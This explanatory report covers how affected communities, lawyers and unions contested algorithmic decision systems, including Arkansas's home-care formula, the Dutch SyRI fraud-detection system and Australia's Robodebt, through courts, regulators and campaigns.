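# How affected communities have contested algorithmic systems, and what this means for overseeing more capable AI

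## What it means to contest an algorithmic system

Governments, schools, employers and companies now use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, a grade, a job or police protection. People affected by these decisions have sometimes contested them and won. One of the better-documented cases began in Arkansas in 2016, when the state started using a formula instead of nurses' judgement to set how many hours of home care a disabled person received. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity, had his hours cut from 56 a week to 32, according to the complaint summarised in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Kemp, 2017). *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes another patient, whose cut nobody at the state agency could explain. That patient wrote in to ask the state to stop using the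 formula and return to assessment by people, rather than only correct the figure.

An algorithmic system is software that makes or shapes decisions about people, together with the organisation's rules for using it. The software may be a hand-written formula or a model that has learned from data. The definition includes the rules because they often cause much of the harm. In Arkansas, a formula sorted patients into 23 tiers from their answers to a 286-question assessment, but officials chose how many hours of care patients in each tier received, and nurses could no longer move a patient to another tier.

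Affected people are those whose income, grades, care, liberty or safety depend on a system's output, whether or not they use it. The owner is the body with the power to change the system or switch it off. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) includes a submission by the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall and others, who want accountability to fall on "the people or institutions with the power to do something about the problem". Those people or institutions can be hard to identify. When job applicants sued Workday, whose software screens candidates for many employers, the company replied that it only supplied a tool and that its clients did the hiring. The court rejected that defence, but *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) lists the case as unresolved, partly because responsibility is divided among so many parties.

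Contestation is action by affected people or their allies to have a decision or a whole system reversed, changed or stopped. It involves a demand that somebody has to answer. Some Amazon drivers put stickers over the cameras that monitored them at work. Under Pi and colleagues' distinction, this is resistance rather than contestation, because it gets around the system without asking anything of its owner.

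Philosophers and computer scientists often work with a narrower idea. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. It distinguishes this from recourse, which is advice on getting a better decision next time. Telling an applicant "You would have got the loan with $5,000 more income" is recourse. It treats the refusal as correct, whereas someone who contests the refusal claims that the lender was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes the evidence that should make such a challenge succeed: the lender relied on false information about the applicant, ignored a fact that would have changed the outcome, or could have used other, equally well-supported models that give different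 results for this applicant. In the last case, the refusal depends on an arbitrary choice of model. These grounds all take the decision-maker's standards as given, but the Arkansas patient was disputing the standards themselves.

### Correcting a decision, changing a system, ending it

People who contest an algorithmic system may want a decision about them reversed, the system changed so that it stops making the same mistake, or the system no longer used at all. These aims are easy to confuse, but they need different arguments.

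A person who wants a decision corrected has to show that it was wrong in their case, while someone who wants the system changed has to show a pattern across decisions. A person who wants the system ended may concede that it works. Johnson and colleagues point out that a more accurate surveillance tool can still violate civil rights, so improving its accuracy doesn't answer that objection. They use the term "abandonment" for an owner's decision to stop developing or using a system because of its harms, and contrast it with repair, which keeps the system running. An owner can abandon a system voluntarily or because a court or legislature forces it to.

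Owners can use the difference between these aims to avoid changing a system. Pi and colleagues found agencies granting exceptions to individual plaintiffs while refusing audits or changes that would have helped everyone else. Participants in *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of public-sector AI, similarly complained that individual challenges mostly serve the individual. The system can also change first. Character.AI, a chatbot company, restricted minors' access to its chats before any of the individual lawsuits against it had ended.

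Some people also lose out when a system ends. According to the patients' own brief, the Arkansas formula cut care hours for 47% of people in the programme and raised them for 43%. People who contest a system don't necessarily speak for everyone it affects.

Winning in court does not guarantee that the system stops, that its owner redoes past decisions, or that anyone is compensated. In Arkansas, a judge barred the home-care formula statewide in 2018 but lifted the ban after the agency adopted a new rule, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). By early 2020, Legal Aid was back in court over cuts under the replacement assessment. Idaho settled a suit over its own formula in 2017, but Pi and colleagues report that it had still not carried out the whole settlement by 2026.

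In most cases where an owner abandoned a system already in use, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the owner reviewed the system's past decisions: employers didn't screen rejected CVs again, and child welfare agencies didn't reopen closed investigations. Payment to the people affected is even rarer. Arkansas agreed in 2023 to pay $460,000 to settle a suit (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023), but the suit had three plaintiffs and the programme served about 11,000 people.

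Practice can also change before the law requires it. Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems in Johnson and colleagues' sample, so counting court judgments would miss most of these cases.

### Six channels

A channel is the route a challenge takes. There are six, and most serious campaigns use several at once.

A court can order a system's owner to disclose evidence, stop using the system or pay. Only people with standing can sue, which usually means people the decision has affected. Suing is also slow and expensive. The lawyers for Idaho's patients worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to get their settlement.

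Complaining to a regulator is usually free. The regulator can investigate a company, fine it or ban it from using a system, as the US Federal Trade Commission did when it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. But the regulator decides how far to pursue a complaint, and its enforcement powers end at the border. Clearview AI, an American face-search company, has largely avoided paying the fines that several European authorities imposed.

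Anyone who can interest journalists, legislators or voters can apply political pressure. This pressure can't compel a change by itself, but it can work very quickly. Two weeks after an Associated Press story, Oregon's human services department halted a four-year pilot of a tool for predicting child maltreatment. The people affected often have to give up some privacy. Arkansas patients let their lawyers film how the cuts had harmed their daily lives, as one of those lawyers recounts in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*.

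Workers who are managed by software, or who build it, can contest it collectively if its owner needs their labour. They can strike, boycott or refuse a project, but they risk their pay and jobs. Protests by Google's staff ended the company's work on Project Maven, a US military AI programme. Protests against Project Nimbus, a deal with the Israeli government, failed because the contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services.

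In an outside audit, people who don't work for a system's owner test how the system behaves. Auditors need skill and some access, and they can't force the owner to do anything, but they produce evidence for the other channels. When Missouri proposed a home-care formula, legal aid groups and researchers got nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and estimated how the formula would affect those patients.

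An individual appeal is the cheapest way for a person to contest a decision about them. It can reverse that decision but usually changes nothing else, and it depends on a reviewer who is willing and able to overrule the software. A lawyer quoted by The Markup (2020) said that officials hearing appeals in Idaho would say it was "beyond my authority and my expertise to question the quality of this result".

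### Legal ideas that recur

Courts and tribunals can review a decision in two ways. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) explains that in merits review, the reviewer examines the facts, law and policy to decide whether the decision was right. In judicial review, a court decides only whether the process was lawful. Many of the best-known victories came through judicial review, so the judge never had to decide whether the software was accurate. In the Arkansas case, for example, the deciding question was whether the state had given proper public notice of its new rule.

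Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A state may interfere with these only if the law provides for it, and only as far as necessary for a legitimate aim such as preventing crime or protecting the economy. To decide whether an interference is necessary, judges apply a proportionality test. They weigh what the state gains against how deeply it intrudes, and ask whether a milder measure would have worked. A Dutch court relied on Article 8 when it ruled against SyRI, a government system for detecting benefits fraud.

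In the United States the corresponding idea is due process. Under the Fourteenth Amendment a state may not take away life, liberty or property without fair procedures. According to teaching slides from Columbia University, this means people have a right to keep receiving welfare payments until the government has followed such procedures. The central requirement is a chance to be heard, which is little use to people who can't find out why their benefits were cut. Idaho called its formula a trade secret, and its patients argued that the secrecy left them no meaningful way to object. A plaintiff who makes this argument doesn't have to prove the formula wrong, but the government can sometimes fix the problem by sending a letter that explains the cut better, and keep using the formula.

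Due process binds governments, while the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, also binds companies. Two of its articles come up repeatedly. The first, Article 15, lets people demand the data an organisation holds about them and, where it has automated a decision, "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), such a data access request is how most people learn that an automated decision was made. Since a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, an organisation that claims trade secrecy must submit that claim to an authority or a court rather than simply refuse to answer.

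Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and are made without meaningful human involvement. A clerk who approves every score doesn't count as meaningful involvement. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. In 2023 the Court of Justice widened the article's scope by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

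Article 22's wording may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, interprets a European Commission proposal as meaning that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise between member states left that change out. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their position in October 2026, but a final text also needs the European Parliament's agreement. Britain has already loosened its version. Since February 2026, it has permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve special categories of data such as health data.

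A class action lets one person or a few sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so that the cost is shared and a win also covers people who never hired a lawyer. Without a class action or something similar, a ruling can be very narrow. The Arkansas Department of Human Services said that the first Arkansas order protected only the seven people who had sued. Class actions are well established in the United States, but participants in *Two Means to an End Goal* thought the EU had barely explored using them to contest algorithmic systems.

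### Why outsiders matter, and how anyone can tell

Contesting these systems matters partly because owners don't reliably catch their own mistakes. Several hundred US hospitals were using a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis when independent investigators found flaws in it, and Epic then rebuilt it. An executive of the National Eating Disorders Association accused a user of lying about harmful advice from its chatbot, then retracted the accusation after a public outcry. One complaint can also expose an error that affects thousands of people, which is one reason Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues for contestability in government. The outsiders were right in both the Epic and chatbot cases, but mistaken complaints leave much less of a record, so these examples don't show how often complaints are correct.

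The same question now arises for companies that build general-purpose AI. Their models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of tasks and act as agents. Pi and colleagues' cases include a copyright suit that won compensation from Anthropic and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development that achieved little. Unlike a home-care patient, someone harmed by a general-purpose model may have no number to dispute and no agency to dispute it with.

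How far we can rely on each of these stories depends on the kind of evidence behind it. Case records, such as judgments and settlements, establish dates, orders and reasons, but the facts in them often come from one side. The Arkansas percentages come from the patients, and their lawyer's later account mentions only the people who faced cuts. Audits show what a system does with particular inputs, but not what staff then do with its output. Appeal counts show how often people who appealed succeeded, but leave out everyone who lacked the time, health or knowledge to try. An experiment can test for a specific effect, such as whether an explanation helps people spot a wrong decision, but usually with much less at stake than somebody's care.

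Freiesleben and colleagues can show by argument, without data on real disputes, that standard explanation methods reveal errors somewhere near a person's case but don't establish that the decision itself was wrong. Without such data, they can't show whether a lender would reverse a decision when challenged.

Comparative samples put many cases side by side and are good for seeing how disputes unfold and which conditions tend to occur together. Their win rates are much less informative. Johnson and colleagues chose 40 cases and Pi and colleagues chose 43, both from publicly documented disputes. A sample that favours famous victories will make contestation look more successful than it is, an error known as selection on success. The two samples also aren't independent, because Pi and colleagues took some of their candidate cases from Johnson's list.

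## Court rulings that stopped SyRI and other government systems

In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication), which the Dutch government used to identify people who might be committing benefits, tax or labour-law fraud. The judges never saw the model and had no means of telling whether it picked the wrong people, which was a large part of why the legislation failed.

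### How SyRI worked

The technique is older than the law that authorised it. The Hague District Court (2020) traced it to projects such as Waterproof, which in 2005 began comparing water companies' consumption figures with the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Someone who claims to live alone but uses enough water for two may be hiding a partner and drawing too high a benefit. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the project, and the agencies moved the work into a closed environment that they called the black box. Between 2008 and 2014 they used SyRI or its precursors in 22 of 160 joint anti-fraud projects. Parliament then gave SyRI a legal basis from 2014. Hendrickx and Wisman (2020), in *The SyRI Victory*, report that no politician voted against it, although the data protection authority and the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, had both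 objected. (Both writers worked for organisations that brought the case.)

The legislation listed 17 categories of data that agencies could link. They included work, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, fines, permits and whether a person had health insurance, though not medical records. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would fall outside the list.

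A project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI. A foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau merged the bodies' files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It then ran the coded records through a risk model. According to the state, the model gave points for each risk indicator, more for rarer ones, and a total above a preset cut-off counted as a potential hit. The foundation restored the identities behind the hits and passed them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who removed false positives and decided which people deserved investigation. The minister sent the resulting risk reports to the bodies that had asked for the project. Police and prosecutors could request them too.

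A risk report marked a person or company as worth investigating, but didn't itself cut anyone's benefit. It could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it unless they asked. The public knew of only a few possible indicators, from examples in the legislative papers: two claimants who registered at different addresses but lived together, a bank balance that grew exponentially in a year, or a person with several lock-up garages who had registered multiple vehicles.

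The agencies launched five projects under the new legislation. Two were in Rotterdam, one was in nearby Capelle aan den IJssel, and one was in Haarlem. The fifth was called G.A.L.O.P. II. At the hearing, the state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

### The claimants and the secret model

A coalition sued in March 2018. It included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two civil rights and privacy groups, an association of psychotherapists, a national council of benefit clients and two well-known writers. FNV, the country's largest trade union, joined later that year.

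The court dismissed the writers' claims because they couldn't show any concrete link between their own lives and SyRI's data processing. It also dismissed the clients' council, which had no legal personality. That left four organisations and the union, but no individual who could say that SyRI had flagged them. Such a plaintiff is very hard to find when a system doesn't notify people. The case could continue because Dutch law lets interest groups sue on behalf of the public. If only identifiable victims could sue, it might well have ended there.

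The state refused to disclose the risk model, its indicators or the data used in any particular project, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019), the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's eyewitness account of the October 2019 hearing, describes how the state's lawyer defended this with the example of the old water project. The lawyer said claimants might leave their taps running if they knew water use was an indicator. The judges also pressed the state on its choice of neighbourhoods. They said that people in Bloemendaal, a rich town, often go to classical concerts and people in a problem district often receive benefits, and asked why the second fact justified using SyRI. The lawyer conceded that the agencies usually had no specific evidence of more fraud in those districts, but the state considered it enough that more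 people there received benefits.

Philip Alston, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, sent the court an amicus brief, a submission from someone who isn't a party to the case. The American Society of International Law quotes the brief's warning of "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society". OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* credits the union and the brief with turning a fairly ordinary privacy complaint into a case about poverty and with attracting the international press. Its author ran the university project that helped prepare the brief, so this isn't a neutral assessment of the brief's importance. The judgment mentions Alston only briefly, as supporting the claimants' argument about discrimination and stigma.

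The union's local work had a more measurable effect. Hendrickx and Wisman recount that FNV members in Rotterdam handed out flyers, put up posters and held a neighbourhood meeting, and that the mayor stopped the city's use of SyRI in July 2019, seven months before the ruling.

### Why the legislation failed

Under Article 8, the state first needed a legitimate aim. The Hague District Court accepted that it had one, because fighting fraud served the country's economic wellbeing. Both sides agreed that the benefits system matters and depends on public money going to the right people. The court also found a pressing social need, relying on uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants objected that SyRI's projects had produced nothing, but the court replied that the state didn't have to prove in advance that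 SyRI worked.

Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, but they disagreed about how badly. The claimants described a dragnet that used deep learning, while the state described a simple decision tree that compared existing records and looked for discrepancies. The court said it couldn't check the state's description because the state had provided nothing objectively verifiable. It assumed for the purposes of the case that SyRI wasn't using self-learning models, but noted that the legislation would have permitted them. It concluded that a risk report significantly affects the person it concerns, even if no investigation or penalty follows.

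Article 8 also requires a law to be clear enough for people to foresee its effects. The court did not decide whether the legislation met this requirement, because it found that the legislation failed the next one, which is to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and intruding on private life.

The secrecy mattered most here. The legislation didn't specify which facts could indicate fraud, what kind of algorithm the model used or how the inspectorate had validated it. The state assured the court that the indicators had been confirmed in practice, but nobody could verify this. People with a risk report therefore couldn't defend themselves against it. The court thought that people whose data went through SyRI without producing a report also had a right to know whether the state had used it properly, but they couldn't find out.

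The same gap made it impossible to rule out discrimination. Because SyRI used so much data and ran only in poor districts, the court saw a real risk that the model would connect fraud with low income or an immigrant background. The state pointed out that analysts checked every hit, but the court found this insufficient because the analysts' selection method was secret too.

The court also objected to the quantity of data. Each agency judged whether its own files were necessary for a project, but no independent body reviewed the combined data beforehand. The steering group that advised the minister consisted largely of agencies with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice wasn't binding. The state also didn't carry out a privacy impact assessment for each project.

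The court objected to the lack of insight into the model, at least "without further legal safeguards to compensate" for it, so the ruling is narrower than a ban on secret models. The court might have accepted a law that kept the indicators secret from the public but had an independent body inspect them. It also said that using risk profiles to choose whom to inspect doesn't in itself violate Article 8.

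### What the court left open

The judges found that SyRI posed a risk of discrimination and that there was no way to assess whether the safeguards neutralised it, but they did not find that SyRI had discriminated. They added that running SyRI only in problem districts wasn't necessarily disproportionate.

The court also declined to decide whether SyRI broke Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. Its view that a risk report has a significant effect covers part of that test, but the parties disputed whether the inspectorate's analysts provided meaningful human involvement. The court said it didn't need to settle that dispute to decide the case under Article 8 of the ECHR. For the same reason, it didn't rule on the other GDPR articles the claimants cited, or on the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

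The coalition won its main demand, but the court rejected several others. It refused to order the state to disclose the risk models used in two projects, because the claimants could seek them through the administrative courts, so the coalition still didn't learn what the indicators were. The court also refused to order the destruction of all the data that SyRI had collected, and it left in place the section of the law that lets agencies pool data to fight fraud without SyRI.

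Formally, the ruling covers only the successful claimants and the people whose interests they represent. In practice it covers nearly everyone, because one claimant, Privacy First, represents all citizens of the Netherlands.

### No appeal, and a new law

The case took 22 months from summons to judgment. In the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), a letter to parliament dated 23 April, the state secretary for social affairs said she wouldn't appeal, partly because SyRI had not proved effective. The government had more or less stopped using the system, with no projects running and no new requests for some time. She also stressed that the court considered new technology a legitimate way to fight fraud. Ordinary risk-based enforcement would continue, and the ministry wanted to develop a replacement with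 better privacy safeguards.

Less than a week later the government sent parliament a bill on data processing by partnerships, known by its Dutch initials, WGS. In Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), the coalition protested to the cabinet that the bill set even fewer limits than the SyRI legislation and let ministers create new partnerships by decree. Privacy First's *Civil rights coalition*, a later appeal to the Senate, calls the bill "Super SyRI". It says that partners could exchange suspicions and blacklists as well as facts, and that private companies could take part. In November 2021 the data protection authority advised the Senate not to adopt the bill.

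The Senate passed an amended version in June 2024. The law took effect on 1 March 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). It covers four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, the integrity of the financial sector, hidden criminal assets, and complex cases such as domestic violence that involve both care services and the police. The law is still in force. On 20 November 2026 the government sent parliament an outside review of its introduction, according to 1848.nl's *Invoeringstoets Wet gegevensverwerkingen door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs)* (2026).

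"Super SyRI", the campaigners' name for the new law, is only partly fair. The four partnerships already existed, and none of them is a general search for benefits fraud in poor neighbourhoods. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that people are notified when the organisations exchange their data, which SyRI's rules never required. But the critics are right that the government still wanted to link files after the judgment. It responded to the weak legal basis by writing a new law.

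### The childcare benefits scandal was a different system

Many accounts conflate SyRI with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the cabinet in January 2021. For example, *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* (Blokker, 2026) attributes the scandal to the use of SyRI on childcare subsidies. It then describes a different system, a machine-learning risk model that the tax authority used to select parents for audits, based on indicators such as a foreign background or the distance between home and nursery.

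The harm also differed. The tax authority paid the childcare allowance in advance, and when it suspected fraud it demanded the whole year's money back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros over a clerical error. This affected more than 35,000 parents. SyRI, by contrast, produced leads for investigators, and the five projects the court listed targeted neighbourhoods or addresses, not childcare claims.

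The two systems are easy to confuse because the tax authority also supplied data to SyRI, SyRI's legal purpose covered allowances, and both became public controversies at about the same time. The SyRI ruling gave the parents in the scandal nothing, but merging the two systems makes it look like their remedy. In its letter of May 2020, the coalition itself cited the scandal as a separate example of what opaque data analysis can do.

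### Narrower rules in Arkansas, Idaho and Houston

The American plaintiffs had no equivalent of Article 8, and their cases depended on older, more technical rules about how a government must treat people.

The Arkansas agency broke the state's administrative procedure law by adopting the formula without proper notice. Ledgerwood and the other patients sued in January 2017, and a judge banned the formula statewide in May 2018. Within days the agency tried to bring it back through an emergency rule, which the judge also blocked. Because the ban rested on the lack of proper notice, it lasted only until the agency adopted a rule properly.

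The federal suit over the replacement assessment, which ended in the 2023 settlement, was again about explanation, with the plaintiffs arguing that the state had cut them off without properly telling them why. Seven years after the first cuts, patients were still litigating over notice, and no court had decided how much care a person with cerebral palsy should get.

Idaho's case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, dealt more closely with how the software worked. The state used a formula to set individual Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and some of them sued in January 2012 after their budgets fell. The early orders dealt with the letters announcing the cuts, which gave no usable reasons, and the judge froze the cuts while the case went on. The plaintiffs then obtained the formula and the data behind it. Richard Eppink, the American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who led the case,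 later said that the state had thrown out two thirds of its records because of errors and built the formula from the rest.

In March 2016 the federal judge ruled that the budget tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, in violation of due process. The due process ruling covered the tool's accuracy as well as the wording of the letters because the plaintiffs had experts who could examine the tool in detail. In a class settlement in January 2017, five years after the suit began, the state agreed to develop a new tool.

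Houston's school district rated teachers with a system called EVAAS, which estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results. The district used the scores to help decide which teachers to keep. SAS, which supplied EVAAS, treated the calculations as a trade secret, so teachers couldn't reproduce their scores or check them for mistakes. The teachers' union sued in 2014.

In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, ruled that the union's due process claim could go to trial, since teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He rejected the union's other constitutional arguments, including the claim that the scores were too irrational a basis for employment decisions. The district settled that October, three and a half years after the suit began, so there was never a final judgment against it. It agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis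 of value-added scores they couldn't verify, and paid the union $237,000 towards its legal costs.

### Britain's visa tool

From 2015 the UK Home Office ran visa applications through a streaming tool that rated each one red, amber or green. Nationality was one of the factors, and officials kept a secret list of nationalities that counted against an applicant. A red rating brought more scrutiny and a greater chance of refusal. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, working with the legal campaign group Foxglove, sought judicial review. They argued that the tool discriminated by race, and that refusals for one nationality raised the risk rating of later applicants of that nationality, which led to further refusals.

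In early August 2020, before any judge had heard the case, the Home Office told the claimants it would stop using the tool within days. It didn't accept their allegations, but it promised a redesign and said it would look at the use of nationality and at unconscious bias.

A government that fights such a case to the end may have to disclose how the tool works and may create a precedent against its other systems. Withdrawing the tool avoids both risks, which probably explains the timing, although the Home Office didn't say so. Withdrawal gives claimants a quick and certain result, but no court finds the tool unlawful, nothing binds the redesign, and people whose visas the Home Office had already refused get no help.

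### What a rights case costs

The lawyers in the Idaho case worked 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for one person, and experts cost $40,000. American civil rights law lets a winning plaintiff recover reasonable legal fees, and the Houston union recovered part of its fees. Someone still has to cover the costs for years without knowing whether the case will succeed. In these cases, legal aid offices, a union and national civil liberties groups did.

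In the Netherlands, the Hague District Court ordered the state, which lost, to pay only €3,250.51 in costs, including €1,900.50 for lawyers, calculated on a fixed scale. This can't have come close to the real cost of a two-year case with a public campaign. Hendrickx and Wisman call the support of the Digital Freedom Fund, which finances such litigation, indispensable. Small costs awards protect claimants who lose, but leave those who win without enough money to fund another case.

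None of these cases compensated everyone the system had harmed. The suits over Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan, which won repayments, sought money from the start.

### Do such rulings only fix procedure?

A common objection to this kind of litigation is that judges correct the procedure but leave the policy in place. Arkansas closely fits this objection, since the state published its rule properly and kept rationing care by standardised assessment. The Dutch government also kept its risk-based enforcement and legislated for more data sharing.

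Idaho and Houston fit it less well. The difference seems to be how hard it is for the owner to fix the defect. Arkansas needed to give public notice and hold a comment period. Houston would have needed to let teachers check calculations that its supplier refused to reveal, and Judge Smith observed that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to drop the policy and leave the trade secret alone. In such a case, a purely procedural right can decide whether the system stays in use. In Idaho, examining the data behind the formula showed that the formula was unsound, so a clearer letter wouldn't have helped.

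Some of these wins may have come because the systems' owners had little left to lose and gave up easily. SyRI had no projects running when the court ruled, and the ministry doubted that the system worked. Houston's school board had already failed to renew its contract for EVAAS in 2016. Five cases are too few to tell how much this mattered compared with the strength of the legal argument. Where a government badly wanted to keep a practice, as with home-care assessments or the Dutch partnerships, it found a lawful way to do so.

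Delay still has some value. Idaho's plaintiffs kept their earlier budgets while the injunction lasted, and a few years of sufficient care matter to a person who needs help getting out of bed.

The court in the SyRI case accepted that a government may profile its citizens to find fraud. Six years later, a Dutch state commission on discrimination took a different view. *Principes voor profilering* (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, 2026) found that profiling by public bodies was still spreading, often without evidence that it worked better than other checks. It recommended that the government stop its current uses of profiling and inspect people at random, or inspect everyone.

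## Lawsuits that won repayment from Robodebt and MiDAS

Unlike SyRI, which gave investigators leads, the Australian scheme that became known as Robodebt sent people bills. The federal government used it from July 2015 to November 2019 to claim back welfare payments from people who appeared to have under-reported their earnings. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

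### How averaging created a debt

Australian working-age benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the benefits service of the Department of Human Services. The tax office recorded what employers paid each person, but as a total for a longer period, often a year. Robodebt divided this total equally between the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

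Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 they earned over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so they seem to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Under a simplified income test that removes 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, an income of A$1,000 cuts the benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, this person would be told to repay A$5,850.

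The method gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. In 2017, social policy researcher Peter Whiteford worked out what the scheme seemed to be doing. He recalls on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that he thought Centrelink couldn't possibly have done that.

According to a government summary of the later Royal Commission report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Centrelink had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their income was steady. Robodebt applied averaging to anyone who didn't prove the result wrong. It sent people a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figures. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from several years earlier, it issued a debt notice. The government could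 then take the money from their tax refund or bank account, or send debt collectors.

In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients didn't respond when the department tried to contact them, far above the rate assumed in the budget plans.

The department also knew that averaging was inaccurate. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand, though people with incorrect debts could still have owed some money. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that year that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The March 2015 proposal to cabinet didn't mention averaging and said that the way of assessing income wouldn't change.

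### Hundreds of tribunal rulings that changed nothing

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could re-examine the facts and cancel the debt. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it didn't provide enough evidence that a debt existed. He made four more such rulings that year, and the department appealed none of them.

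Other tribunal members were reaching similar conclusions. Justice Murphy counted about 29 decisions rejecting averaging by the end of May 2017. The Royal Commission later counted 431 cases in which the tribunal wasn't satisfied with an averaged debt and 114 in which it accepted averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. A minister's speech, published as the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the first figure at 424. On the newspaper's figures, people who reached a ruling on this point won about four times in five. The commissioner found that the 114 decisions for the government hadn't considered the relevant law.

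These wins had so little effect because the tribunal's first tier held its hearings in private, didn't publish its decisions and couldn't bind the department in other cases. If the department wanted to keep the scheme, it had good reason to accept these losses instead of appealing. Each loss it accepted ended only one debt, whereas an appeal to the second tier would make the case public, and another loss there could undermine every averaged debt.

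It is less clear how far officials planned this. The commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", but it also blamed a culture in which staff didn't reflect on serious legal challenges. The department's chief counsel admitted she had failed to set up a system for monitoring the legal issues that tribunal rulings raised.

Public pressure had more effect than the early rulings, but it did not end income averaging. The Conversation's *The rise of robodebt* dates the #NotMyDebt campaign on Twitter to 26 December 2016. A small group of activists collected people's stories on a website and popularised the name "robodebt". Within weeks the department had paused some reviews. It later required a staff member to take a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt.

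The human services minister, Alan Tudge, used individual recipients' information in the media to discourage complaints, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of his power. The department and its critics also argued about how often the scheme was wrong. About 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% mistakes. The 20% figure didn't measure the scheme's error rate, because many of the debts in the 80% came from averaging.

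The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, might have stopped Robodebt in 2017. Officials at Social Services at first withheld the 2014 legal advice from his office, then handed over the advice but falsely explained that the scheme had since changed. In April 2017 he reported that Robodebt was operating lawfully, and ministers used his report to defend it. According to the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission, most of the people the scheme targeted were targeted after early 2017, with 681,292 reviews under the revised version.

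### The case the government couldn't settle quietly

In early 2019 Victoria Legal Aid took a case to the Federal Court for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The department recalculated her debt as zero, which left her little to sue over. The lawyers then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. The government dropped most of her debt too, but she could still claim interest on the money it had taken, so the court could consider whether the debt had been lawful.

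While Amato's case was pending, the government asked the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser below the attorney-general, for advice on averaging. He said in September 2019 that the practice didn't comply with social security law. In November the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and on 27 November it agreed to court declarations that Amato's debt was invalid.

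The court declared that the information before the official who made the decision couldn't have shown that Amato owed the money. The same reasoning applied to everyone with a similar debt. Carney had said much the same in private two and a half years earlier, but in a public Federal Court case the government couldn't limit the consequences to one debt.

### The first class action

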